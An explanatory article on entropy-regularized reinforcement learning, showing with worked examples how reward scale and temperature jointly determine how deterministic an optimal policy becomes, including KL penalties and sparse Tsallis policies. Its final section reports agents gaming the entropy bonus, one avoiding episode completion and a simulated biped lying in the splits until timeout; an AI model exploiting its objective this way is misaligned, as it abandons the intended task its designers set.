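# Reward magnitude, temperature and policy determinism in entropy-regularized reinforcement learning

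## What are reward magnitude, temperature and entropy in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions from numerical rewards. The agent acts, receives a reward, and over many attempts shifts toward the actions that led to higher rewards. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, often called maximum entropy reinforcement learning, adds a second aim, which is to keep the agent's choices random. A number called the temperature sets how much reward that randomness is worth. Several well-known algorithms for robot control work this way, and developers of language models use a closely related penalty.

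An agent that only maximizes reward has the same best behavior whether its designers score the task in single points or in thousands. But if randomness is also worth a fixed number of points, scoring the task in thousands makes randomness worth very little by comparison, so the best behavior becomes more predictable.

### One parcel, three routes

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel to a loading dock. At each step it is in some state, which determines the actions it can take. From the start, the robot can enter a hall or a yard. The hall has two doors to the dock, left and right, and the yard has a single gate to the dock. Reaching the dock gives a reward of 10, entering the yard gives a reward of −1 because the parcel gets wet, and everything else gives a reward of 0.

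The return is the total reward along a run. Designers usually discount it, multiplying each reward by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step the agent waits for it. With γ = 0.9, each route through the hall has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the route through the yard has a return of −1 + 9 = 8. The difference of 1 is the value gap. Roy (2024) gives a rule of thumb in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to roughly 100 steps.

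A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is more deterministic the more probability it puts on a single action in each state. The best expected return here is 9, and every policy that always enters the hall achieves it, regardless of how often it chooses each of the two doors. These policies are all equally good under the ordinary reinforcement learning objective.

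Multiplying every reward by a positive number k, the reward scale, multiplies every run's return by k, so a policy π with expected return J(π) now has expected return kJ(π). The ranking of policies stays the same, and so does the set of optimal policies. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) uses the same argument in its proof. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count scale among the differences between reward functions that never change the optimal policy.

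The factor k must multiply every reward, including costs. With k = 10, the robot's returns are 90 and 80, so the value gap is 10. Raising only the prize at the dock from 10 to 100 adds 90 to the return of all three routes, so the returns become 99 and 98 and the gap stays at 1.

### Putting a price on randomness

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For probabilities p₁ to pₙ it is

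H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ),

and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A policy that picks between two actions at 50/50 has an entropy of log 2, about 0.693 nats. At 90/10 the figure is 0.325, at 99/1 it is 0.056, and a certain choice has an entropy of zero.

Entropy in nats is hard to picture, but its exponential gives the effective number of means a policy uses. A "means" is any way for the agent to obtain reward, such as a single action, a whole route or a type of solution. A policy that uses n means equally often has an effective number of exactly n. For the two-action policies above, the effective number is 2 at 50/50, then 1.38, 1.06 and finally 1. At 99/1 both actions are still possible, but the policy behaves almost as if there were only one.

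The regularized objective adds this quantity to the reward. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, add up, over the states that the agent visits, the reward plus α times the entropy of the policy in that state. With discounting, the form that Roy gives, the objective is

E[ Σ γᵗ ( rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

where rₜ and sₜ are the reward and state at step t. The weight α is the entropy temperature. As α shrinks to zero, the ordinary objective comes back.

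The table shows scores for three of the robot's possible policies. Entropy at the doors is multiplied by 0.9 because it comes one step later. The third policy reaches the doors only half the time.

| Policy | Expected return (k = 1) | Discounted entropy | Score at k = 1, α = 2 | Score at k = 10, α = 2 | Score at k = 1, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, always the left door | 9 | 0 | 9.00 | 90.00 | 9.00 |
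| Hall, doors at 50/50 | 9 | 0.62 | 10.25 | 91.25 | 9.12 |
| Hall or yard at 50/50, doors at 50/50 | 8.5 | 1.01 | 10.51 | 87.01 | 8.70 |

At the original scale with α = 2, the most random policy comes out ahead, although it gives up half a point of return. After a tenfold increase in the rewards it comes last. (None of the three is the true optimum, whose probabilities follow an exponential formula.)

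The last two columns rank the policies identically, and apart from rounding each score in one is ten times its neighbor in the other. This holds in general. Writing H(π) for the discounted entropy of the whole policy,

kJ(π) + αH(π) = k [ J(π) + (α/k) H(π) ].

The positive factor k in front does not change which policy is best, so the optimal policy depends on k and α only through their ratio k/α. Multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing α by 10.

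Haarnoja and colleagues stop writing the temperature α partway through the soft actor-critic paper, since scaling the reward by 1/α can always absorb it. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018), a related paper on a four-legged robot, uses "reward scale" and "temperature" interchangeably, one as the reciprocal of the other. It also points out that the scale of the reward does not affect the optimal policy in conventional reinforcement learning, but in entropy-regularized reinforcement learning someone has to tune it for each environment, and a poor choice can badly hurt performance.

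The equivalence means that both versions have the same optimal policy. Training may still behave differently in each if the learning rate and other settings are left unchanged.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Often the designers want the agent to stay close to some existing behavior instead of close to pure chance. They choose a reference policy and subtract a penalty for leaving it. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where β is the KL coefficient and the divergence in a given state is

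D(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ),

with the sum running over the actions a. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

If the reference is uniform, giving each of n actions probability 1/n, the formula reduces to D = log n − H(π). For a 90/10 policy over two actions, D = 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Subtracting βD is the same as adding βH(π) and subtracting β log n. The agent cannot change log n, so this is equivalent to the entropy bonus with β in place of α. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, use the KL form throughout because it is a bit more general. They also note that rescaling the rewards can eliminate the temperature in this form too, so the relevant ratio is k/β.

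The term log n is constant only if every state offers the same actions and the number of steps does not depend on the policy. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) meets the first condition by assuming a reference that is the same in every state. The parcel robot example does not meet it, since the hall has two exits and the yard has one. An entropy bonus rewards the robot for entering a room with a choice of doors, but a KL penalty toward a uniform reference does not. With the entropy bonus, the policy in the table that splits evenly between hall and yard overtakes the hall-only policy with random doors once α exceeds about 1.31. With the KL penalty, it does so once β exceeds about 0.72.

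When the reference is not uniform, the penalty can work against randomness. If the reference takes the left door 90 percent of the time, a policy that uses both doors equally incurs a divergence of 0.51, while one that matches the reference incurs none. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes the same effect on exploration: the penalty discourages the agent from exploring where the reference is nearly certain and encourages it where the reference is uncertain. So a KL penalty preserves variety only to the extent that the reference has it. If the reference has some randomness, the penalty still disfavors a fully deterministic policy. In a two-action example in *Will it Blend?* (2018), a policy that always goes right incurs a penalty of the temperature times log 2, and a policy that goes left with some small probability does better.

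This version is the one that matters for language models. There the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reference policy is usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training began, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) carries out the division by the reward scale explicitly for this setting and is left with the ratio of the KL coefficient to the scale. Other work puts the plain entropy bonus back. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) writes the objective as reward plus α times entropy and treats the whole response to a prompt as a single action. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments supply the reward.)

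### The other temperature

The "temperature" setting in many language models' programming interfaces is the sampling temperature. The software divides a trained model's scores by this number when it generates output. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 90 and 10 percent at a sampling temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become about 99 and 1 percent, and at 2 they become 75 and 25 percent. Changing the setting does not change the model itself.

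The entropy temperature α is used during training and affects what the model learns. Because the return includes entropy, an agent can learn to move toward states where it will have good options later. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, stress that older exploration methods differ because they randomize the current choice without planning for later randomness.

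### Why designers add the bonus

The entropy bonus has more than one origin. Haarnoja and colleagues list papers by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) among the earlier studies of similar objectives. Much of the framework for maximum entropy reinforcement learning came from another line of work, on modeling people. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues aimed to infer drivers' route preferences from how they drove. Real drivers are inconsistent, so a model in which everyone takes the single best route fits them poorly. A model that allows for some randomness can treat an odd turn as a mistake.

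*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extended the idea to settings where information arrives step by step, and Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, developed it at length. Causal entropy measures only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what it knows when it makes them. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy of the whole trajectory would also include the randomness of the environment, so an agent that maximized it would lean toward actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

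Soft Q-learning, from the 2017 paper by Haarnoja and colleagues, applied the objective to neural networks with continuous actions such as joint movements. Most earlier methods needed small tables or very simple distributions. Soft actor-critic followed in 2018. It used one network to choose actions and others to estimate their value, and it did well on simulated robots.

For these two algorithms, the reasons were practical. An agent that keeps trying different actions explores more and is less likely to settle early on a mediocre strategy. The designers also hoped for more stable training. The soft Q-learning paper most emphasizes that the agent learns many ways of doing a task, not just the best one. A robot that has learned many ways to move forward is a good starting point for training a specific gait, and it has alternatives if something blocks one of them.

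The entropy bonus can also do harm. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) constructs a toy task in which, at α = 1, the bonus makes the wrong branch look better than the right one. PPO, a widely used training algorithm included for comparison, finds the correct policy. Multiplying the rewards at the end of the task by α extends the example to any other positive temperature, because of the k/α equivalence.

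### What exactly becomes narrower?

A policy can lose variety in its actions within a state, in its routes, or in its types of solution, and it can lose one kind without losing the others. The robot's solutions can be classed as "indoors" or "outdoors". If it chooses evenly between hall and yard and evenly between the doors, it uses the three routes 25, 25 and 50 percent of the time. It then has two effective actions at the start, two effective types of solution, and 2.83 effective routes.

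Suppose the agent now always enters the hall but still picks a door at random. It has two effective routes, but only one type of solution is left. If it instead splits evenly between hall and yard but always takes the left door, it again has two effective routes, and both types of solution remain. Measuring only routes would therefore not distinguish these two policies.

The entropy bonus applies directly to actions and indirectly to routes. It has no term for types of solution, which depend on how someone chooses to group the routes. As Roy points out, maximum entropy training therefore favors end states that the agent can reach by many paths. This may suit a video game character that should move in varied ways, but finding many ways to assemble the same molecule is of little use in drug discovery, where only the finished molecule matters.

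For language models, too, it matters which entropy is meant. *Probe with Participation Trophies* distinguishes between the entropy of the next token, of the whole response, and of the final answers extracted from the responses. A model can phrase its working differently on every attempt and still give the same answer each time.

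## Why does a larger reward make a single choice less random?

The simplest case is a single choice: the agent picks one of n means, receives its reward and stops. If means i is worth rᵢ at the original scale, the best policy is the set of probabilities p₁ to pₙ that maximizes

k Σ pᵢ rᵢ + α H(p).

### The exponential policy

Suppose the agent moves a tiny amount of probability, ε, from means j to means i. Its expected reward changes by εk(rᵢ − rⱼ). Each term −p log p in the entropy changes at the rate −log p − 1, so the entropy changes by ε(log pⱼ − log pᵢ). The rarer means i is, the more entropy the move adds. At the best policy no small move in either direction can raise the total, so the two effects must cancel. This gives

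log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = k(rᵢ − rⱼ)/α.

The left side is the log-odds of the two means, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Only one set of probabilities satisfies this for every pair and also sums to 1:

pᵢ = exp(k rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(k rⱼ/α).

This is the exponential policy, also called the softmax or Boltzmann policy. To show that nothing beats it, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, rewrites the regularized score of an arbitrary policy as a constant minus the temperature times that policy's KL divergence from the exponential one. The divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, so there is exactly one optimum. (Dymetman's proof is for a KL penalty, which includes the entropy bonus as the uniform-reference case.)

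*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the same policy from a monotonicity condition and the requirement that the odds between two means should not depend on which other means are available. The entropy bonus follows from these conditions, so it does not have to be assumed.

### Only the value gaps matter

The log-odds of two actions depend on the difference between their rewards, not on the rewards' level. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore leaves the policy unchanged, as *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) states explicitly. Two actions worth 101 and 100 get the same odds as two worth 1 and 0, and an agent with four actions worth a million points each picks among them uniformly at random at any temperature above zero. Large rewards do not make a choice less random by themselves, but multiplying every reward by a factor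 greater than one does, because it widens the gaps between them.

The odds of choosing one action over another grow exponentially with the gap between their rewards. Multiplying all rewards by k therefore raises the odds to the power k. If the agent prefers one action to another by 2 to 1, a tenfold increase in the rewards makes the odds 1,024 to 1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) works out a case with a reward gap of 0.1 and a KL coefficient of 0.001, a value it describes as common. If the reference policy gives the two outputs equal probability, the optimal policy makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

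### Four means at four scales

In this example, an agent chooses among four options worth 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, with α = 1. When the reward scale k is 0, the agent chooses each option 25 percent of the time. The table gives the optimal policy for larger k, and its last column gives the average reward in the original units.

| k | Worth 1.0 | Worth 0.9 | Worth 0.5 | Worth 0 | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of means | Average reward |
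|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.7% | 31.4% | 21.1% | 12.8% | 1.322 | 3.75 | 0.735 |
| 5 | 59.0% | 35.8% | 4.8% | 0.4% | 0.848 | 2.33 | 0.936 |
| 20 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.004% | <0.001% | 0.366 | 1.44 | 0.988 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.005% | <0.001% | <0.001% | 0.0005 | 1.0005 | 1.000 |

As k increases, the agent first becomes unlikely to choose the actions with the largest gaps to the best one. The odds of choosing the best action over another reach 100 to 1 when k times the gap in their values is about 4.6. This happens at k = 4.6 for the action worth 0, at 9.2 for the one worth 0.5, and only at 46 for the one worth 0.9. By k = 20 the agent almost always picks one of the top two, and nearly all the remaining randomness is in the choice between them.

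The second-best means does not lose ground from the start. Its probability climbs from 25 percent to about 37 percent around k = 3.5 and only then declines. With λ = k/α, the probability of means i changes at the rate

dpᵢ/dλ = pᵢ (rᵢ − E[r]),

where E[r] is the average reward under the current policy. A means gains probability while it is better than that average. As k grows the average rises too, until it passes 0.9 and the second-best means starts to shrink.

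The randomness of a choice depends on the number of actions as well as the gaps in value between them. Suppose one action is worth 1, the others are worth nothing, and k/α = 5. The agent picks the good action 98 percent of the time against 3 alternatives, 60 percent against 100, and 13 percent against 1,000. Each worthless action is as unlikely relative to the good one as before, but together they take up more of the probability. *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) traces this to the range of the entropy bonus. With n actions, entropy runs from 0 to log n, so the same temperature regularizes a large set of actions more strongly than a small one. The paper proposes dividing the temperature by log n, which in this example raises the probability of the good action above 99 percent in all three cases.

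### The rate at which entropy falls

The table suggests that entropy always falls as k rises. A short calculation proves it. Let Z be the sum of the terms exp(λrᵢ), the denominator of the exponential policy. Differentiating its logarithm gives

d(log Z)/dλ = Σ rᵢ exp(λrᵢ)/Z = E[r].

Differentiating once more, with the rate dpᵢ/dλ from above, gives

dE[r]/dλ = Σ pᵢ rᵢ (rᵢ − E[r]) = E[r²] − E[r]² = Var(r),

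the variance of the reward under the agent's own policy. Since log pᵢ = λrᵢ − log Z, the entropy is H = log Z − λE[r]. Its derivative is therefore

dH/dλ = E[r] − E[r] − λ Var(r) = −λ Var(r).

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves the same identity for a general Boltzmann distribution. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every action with nonzero probability has the same value. So for positive λ, entropy falls as λ increases if those actions differ in value, and otherwise stays constant.

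Increasing the reward has little effect on randomness when rewards are tiny compared with the temperature, because λ is close to zero, or when they are very large, because the variance is close to zero. Doubling tiny rewards therefore changes little. In the example, going from k = 0 to k = 1 lowers the effective number only from 4 to 3.75. The entropy falls by 0.114 nats per unit of k at k = 1, by 0.078 at k = 5 and by 0.021 at k = 20. At k = 100 it has almost stopped falling, since the agent nearly always picks the same means.

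### An exact tie at the top

If a fifth means is added, also worth 1.0, the effective number of means is 4.72, 3.30, 2.42 and 2.00 at k = 1, 5, 20 and 100, and no larger k can bring it below 2. The log-odds between the two best means are k × 0/α = 0 at every scale, so their probabilities are always equal and neither can exceed one half. The other probabilities are smaller still. Entropy is the average of log(1/pᵢ), and every term in that average is at least log 2 because no pᵢ exceeds one half. The entropy is therefore at least log 2, and its exponential, the effective number of means, is at least 2.

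With m means tied for best, the same argument gives a floor of m. In the limit of infinite k every inferior means vanishes, and the policy is uniform over the tied ones. The optimal policy is thus only as deterministic as the rewards allow. (Whether a learning algorithm finds and keeps this even split is a separate matter.)

Unlike an exact tie, a near-tie gives way to a clear preference when k is large enough. If the fifth means were worth 0.999, the agent would still split the top two about 52 to 48 at k = 100, and the policy would look much like the one with the exact tie. At k = 4,600, the odds would be about 100 to 1 in favor of the better one.

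### Why no means reaches zero, and how sparse policies change that

At k = 100, the worthless means in the original example has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. In practice a robot would never choose it, but the probability stays above zero for any finite k.

Suppose the agent always picks the best means at k = 100, then shifts some probability to the one worth 0.9. The scaled gap is 10. Shifting 1 percent lowers expected reward by 0.1 and adds 0.056 nats of entropy, so at α = 1 it lowers the objective. Shifting one part in a million lowers expected reward by 0.00001 and adds about 0.000015 nats, so it raises the objective. A small enough shift always raises the objective, because the slope of −p log p becomes infinite as p approaches zero while the reward gap stays finite. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games* makes the same point about the gradient of entropy at the boundary of the set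 of probability distributions.

Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, saw this as a defect when there are many actions, because the small probabilities of poor actions add up. They replaced Shannon entropy, the measure in use so far, with a special case of Tsallis entropy, a generalization that comes from physics:

W(p) = ½ (1 − Σ pᵢ²).

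The slope of this bonus in each pᵢ is −pᵢ, which is finite everywhere, so a large enough gap can outweigh it. For a single choice, the optimal policy becomes

pᵢ = max(k rᵢ/α − τ, 0),

where the threshold τ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If K means keep a positive probability, τ is the sum of their scaled values k rᵢ/α, minus 1, divided by K. Any means whose scaled value is at or below τ gets exactly zero.

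To find out which means survive, Lee and colleagues rank them from best to worst. The i-th best means stays in use if

α + i · k r₍ᵢ₎ > k (r₍₁₎ + … + r₍ᵢ₎).

Rearranging this shows that the policy stops choosing a means once the gaps between its value and those of all the better means add up to α/k. In the example, the gaps for the worthless means are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, which add up to 2.4, so the policy stops choosing it at k = 1/2.4, or about 0.42. The gaps for the means worth 0.5 add up to 0.9, so it is dropped at about k = 1.11. The means worth 0.9 has a single gap of 0.1 and is dropped at k = 10, which leaves the policy fully deterministic. The exponential policy at k = 10 still picks the second-best means 27 percent of the time.

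Part of that contrast comes from the size of the bonuses. With four actions, W is at most 0.375, while Shannon entropy can reach 1.386, so the same α produces less randomness in the sparse version. The exact zero probabilities are a difference in kind, because no adjustment of α produces them with Shannon entropy.

Martins and Astudillo (2016) had already derived the formula in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, for classifiers and for the attention mechanism in neural networks. Their sparsemax function maps a list of scores to the probability distribution closest to it in Euclidean distance. They showed that as the temperature falls, softmax and sparsemax both approach an even split among the best options, but sparsemax reaches it at a temperature above zero. If m options tie for best and the next one is lower by g, sparsemax reaches the even split once α/k is no larger than m × g. In the five-means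 example, the means worth 0.9 therefore drops out at k = 5 instead of k = 10, because two means are now tied above it, and the tied pair stays at 50/50 for all larger k. Sparse policies therefore lack the independence property of the exponential policy, because a third means can change the odds between two others.

Lee and colleagues also bounded how much expected reward each policy can lose through randomness in a single choice. For the exponential policy, the loss is at most α log n, where n is the number of actions, and this bound grows without limit as n increases. For the sparse policy, the bound is α(n − 1)/(2n), which is always below α/2. Both bounds are in units of scaled reward, so in the original units they are proportional to 1/k.

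On a simulated unicycle with 25 possible actions, raising the temperature α from 0.1 to 100 increased the share of actions with positive probability from 24 to 99 percent under the sparse policy and from 79 to 100 percent under the exponential policy. The exponential policy's formula gives every action a positive probability at any of these temperatures, so the 79 percent probably reflects probabilities too small for the computation to register. In a separate test of 28 algorithms on a simulated inverted pendulum, four of the best five chose their exploratory actions with the sparse policy, though each result averaged only three runs.

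Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs*, built another learning algorithm on the sparse objective and found that it helped most when there were many actions. More recently, *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) adds Tsallis regularization to a version of PPO. A survey, *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats the index q in the general Tsallis formula as an adjustable parameter. A q near 1 gives the exponential policy, q = 2 gives the sparse one, and a large q gives a policy that almost always picks the best action.

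### When the reference policy is not uniform

With a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus, the optimal policy multiplies the reference by the exponential factor:

pᵢ ∝ π_ref(i) exp(k rᵢ/β).

The log-odds, as GX-Chen and colleagues write them, gain a second term:

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = log(π_ref(i) / π_ref(j)) + k(rᵢ − rⱼ)/β.

The new term is zero when the reference policy is uniform, so everything above still holds. A larger reward can make the choice more random under any other reference policy.

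Suppose the reference policy picks the first of two options 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent, but the first has a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. As k/β increases, the agent picks the second option more often, until the two are equally likely and then until it picks the second almost every time.

| k/β | Probability of the better means | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of means | Divergence from the reference |
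|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.33 | 1.38 | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.54 | 1.72 | 0.07 |
| 2.20 (ln 9) | 50% | 0.69 | 2.00 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.22 | 1.25 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 99.96% | 0.004 | 1.00 | 2.30 |

Entropy peaks where the two terms of the log-odds cancel, at k/β = ln 9, and falls as k/β increases further. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same condition to predict when a policy will switch its preference. In one of their simulations, two outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference policy's log-probability was 1.9 higher for the lower-reward output. The condition predicts a switch at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132. The trained policy did switch its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

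Repeating the earlier calculation with a general reference gives

dH/dλ = −λ Var(r) − Cov(r, log π_ref),

with λ now equal to k/β and both quantities taken under the current policy. The covariance is negative when the better means tend to be the ones that the reference rarely picks. If it is negative enough, entropy rises with the reward scale. If the reference already leans toward the better means, the covariance is positive and entropy falls from the start, faster than it would from the variance term alone.

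The divergence from the reference equals λE[r] − log Z, where Z now weights each exponential by the reference probability. Its derivative with respect to λ is λ Var(r), so the divergence rises with the reward scale for every reference, as long as the means differ. If the reference is uniform, moving farther from it also makes the policy less random. For other references, a larger reward scale still increases the divergence but may not reduce randomness.

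The same ratio k/β can also produce very different degrees of determinism, depending on the reference. Dymetman considers outputs that a checker marks as correct (reward 1) or incorrect (reward 0), as is common in language model training. For 90 percent of outputs to be correct, k/β has to be about 4.4 if the reference is correct 10 percent of the time and about 2.2 if it is correct half the time. If the reference is already correct 90 percent of the time, k/β can be zero.

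As k goes to infinity, the policy now approaches the reference restricted to the choices with the highest mean reward, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, instead of an even split among those choices. In Dymetman's illustration, a reference gives five outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. The limiting policy gives those three probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and the effective number of outputs falls from 4.78 to 2.86.

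That is slightly below 3, so the floor from the previous example no longer fully applies. Means with equal rewards keep their reference ratio, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, and neither k nor β affects it. If two means tie for best and the reference splits them 90/10, the optimal policy also splits them 90/10 at every scale, and its effective number of means can fall to 1.38.

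## What happens to whole routes over many steps?

In a task with many steps, the exponential formula for a single choice still gives the best policy in each state, but with the immediate reward replaced by a score that adds all later rewards and later entropy bonuses to it. The score has to include these because an action also determines where the agent ends up and what choices it has there.

### The soft Bellman equations

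In ordinary reinforcement learning, the Bellman equations define such a score recursively. An action is worth its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and a state is worth as much as its best action. Entropy regularization changes only the second rule. The soft Bellman equations and the policy that follows from them are

Q(s, a) = k r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α),

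π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/α ),

where s′ is the next state and the expectation covers any randomness in the environment. In the soft Q-learning paper, Haarnoja and colleagues prove that repeating the first two equations, from any bounded starting guess, converges to the correct values.

The expression for V is a log-sum-exp. With n actions, it lies between the value of the best action and that value plus α log n. At α = 1, a state whose two actions have values 10 and 10 has a soft value of 10.69, while one whose actions have values 10 and 5 has a soft value of 10.007. A state therefore has a higher value when it leaves several good continuations open, and poor continuations add almost nothing. As α goes to zero, this extra value disappears and the log-sum-exp becomes an ordinary maximum. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes one interpretation of the entropy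 term, in which it smooths that maximum.

Increasing the reward scale k raises the Q values, but the premium still cannot exceed α log n. In the original reward units, this limit is (α/k) log n, which shrinks as k grows.

In the parcel robot example, the hall's two doors add a premium of 2 log 2 to its soft value at α = 2, or 1.25 after discounting. The log-odds of choosing the hall over the yard are therefore k/2 + 0.62. At k = 1 the robot enters the hall 75 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent if the hall had a single door. At k = 10 the second door makes little difference, raising the probability from 99.3 to 99.6 percent.

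### An open region against a corridor

Suppose an agent starts at a fork. One branch is a corridor with no further choices. The other leads to a region with four two-way choices in a row, which makes 16 routes. Each of the 16 routes has return R, and the corridor's return is R + 0.5. Moves are deterministic, there is no discounting, and the temperature α is 1.

Each two-way choice adds log 2 to the value of the region, so the region is worth kR + log 16 and the corridor is worth k(R + 0.5). The log-odds of the corridor are

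0.5k − log 16.

The corridor has the higher return at every scale, but the agent takes it more than half the time only when k exceeds 2 log 16, or about 5.5.

| k | Probability of the corridor | Effective number of actions at the fork | Effective number of routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 1.25 | 17 |
| 1 | 9% | 1.36 | 16.8 |
| 5.5 | 50% | 2.00 | 8 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.38 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 1.01 | 1.01 |

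Inside the region, the agent makes each of the four choices at 50/50 for every k, because the continuations are equally good. Its routes become less varied as k grows because it enters the region less often. At the fork, larger rewards at first make the choice more random, since they weaken the agent's strong preference for the region. Someone who measured entropy only inside the region could therefore conclude that reward scale has no effect, while someone who measured it only at the fork could conclude that larger rewards increase randomness.

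The effective number of routes falls throughout. When moves are deterministic and there is no discounting, multiplying the action probabilities along a route makes the intermediate V terms cancel, which leaves

P(route) = exp( (k × return − V(s₀))/α ),

where s₀ is the starting state. The agent behaves as if it made a single choice among all 17 routes, so the earlier results for single choices apply to routes as well.

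If the environment is random, this formula fails, but a weaker result survives. Let π₁ be optimal at scale k₁ and π₂ at a larger scale k₂, and let H again be the discounted entropy of the whole policy. Each policy scores at least as well as the other at its own scale:

k₁J(π₁) + αH(π₁) ≥ k₁J(π₂) + αH(π₂),

k₂J(π₂) + αH(π₂) ≥ k₂J(π₁) + αH(π₁).

Adding the two lines gives (k₂ − k₁)(J(π₂) − J(π₁)) ≥ 0, so π₂ has at least as high a return as π₁. The first line then implies that H(π₂) is no larger than H(π₁). A larger reward scale can raise entropy in some states, as it does at the fork, but it cannot raise the total entropy that the agent collects.

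A KL penalty toward a uniform reference replaces the sum inside V with an average, which removes the region's pull, as it did for the robot's doors. At β = 1, the log-odds of taking the corridor are then 0.5k, so the agent takes it 62 percent of the time at k = 1.

### A narrow path to the reward

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* examines the common situation where good outcomes require precision. In its toy task, each action is a number between −1 and 1. From the start, negative numbers lead to a good state and all others lead to a bad one. In the good state, numbers from −0.1 to 0.1 give a reward of 1, and all others give −20. In the bad state, every number gives −1.

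For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum in V, so the width of the acceptable range replaces the number of actions. Ignoring the task's slight discounting, the good state has a soft value of about 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61 and the bad one −1 + log 2 = −0.31. The bad state ranks higher because the agent can act completely at random there without losing reward, and this outweighs the difference of 2 in reward. If all rewards are multiplied by k, the good state's soft value minus the bad state's is 2k − log 10, so the ranking reverses once k exceeds about 1.15.

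The paper also proves that, for any task with continuous actions, one can add states that make an arbitrary policy at a chosen state optimal under the entropy objective without changing the ordinary optimum. However, designing these states requires knowing the temperature. Since the entropy objective approaches the ordinary one as α/k shrinks, a large enough reward scale should stop any particular set of added states from having this effect.

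The same problem appears in a simulated quadrotor, which has to make precise corrections to stay on its path. Soft actor-critic learned the task with simplified flight dynamics but always failed with realistic ones, while PPO could succeed from the same starting point. The theorem concerns the policy that training converges to, so more exploration would not remove the problem.

### Agents that avoid finishing

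An agent stops collecting entropy bonuses when its episode ends. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) shows the consequences with a task called SIMPLECHAIN, which has five nodes in a row. The agent starts at the left end, receives a reward of −0.05 for every step, and can end the episode only by reaching the right end. Walking straight there takes four steps, for a total reward of −0.2.

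An action is again a number between −1 and 1, where numbers from 0.8 up move the agent right and the rest move it left. A uniformly random action has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats. This equals the entropy of a fair choice between two actions, although here a random action moves right only one time in ten. With α = 0.2, the entropy bonus is about 0.14 per step, so acting at random earns a net 0.09 per step. Finishing earns nothing further, so the agent does better by never finishing.

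In nine training runs with α fixed at 0.2, soft actor-critic made hardly any progress, and its value estimates kept rising. When the algorithm adjusted α automatically, it learned to finish every time, but only after more training. Yu and colleagues call the effect reward inflation. They tried two remedies: subtracting a running average from the entropy bonus, and leaving the bonus out of the value estimates while still using entropy when updating the policy. With either remedy, the algorithm solved the task, even with α fixed.

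A larger reward scale would also help. The highest possible entropy for this range of actions is log 2, so once k exceeds about 2.8, 0.05k is greater than 0.2 × log 2 and every extra step is a net loss, however randomly the agent acts.

Yu and colleagues found a more natural case in a simulated two-legged robot. The robot could earn 300 points by walking to a distant goal and lost 100 if it fell. Partway through training with soft actor-critic, it learned to do the splits and stay on the ground until the 1,600-step time limit, collecting entropy bonuses. The robot took a long time to unlearn this, even after the bonus had become very small.

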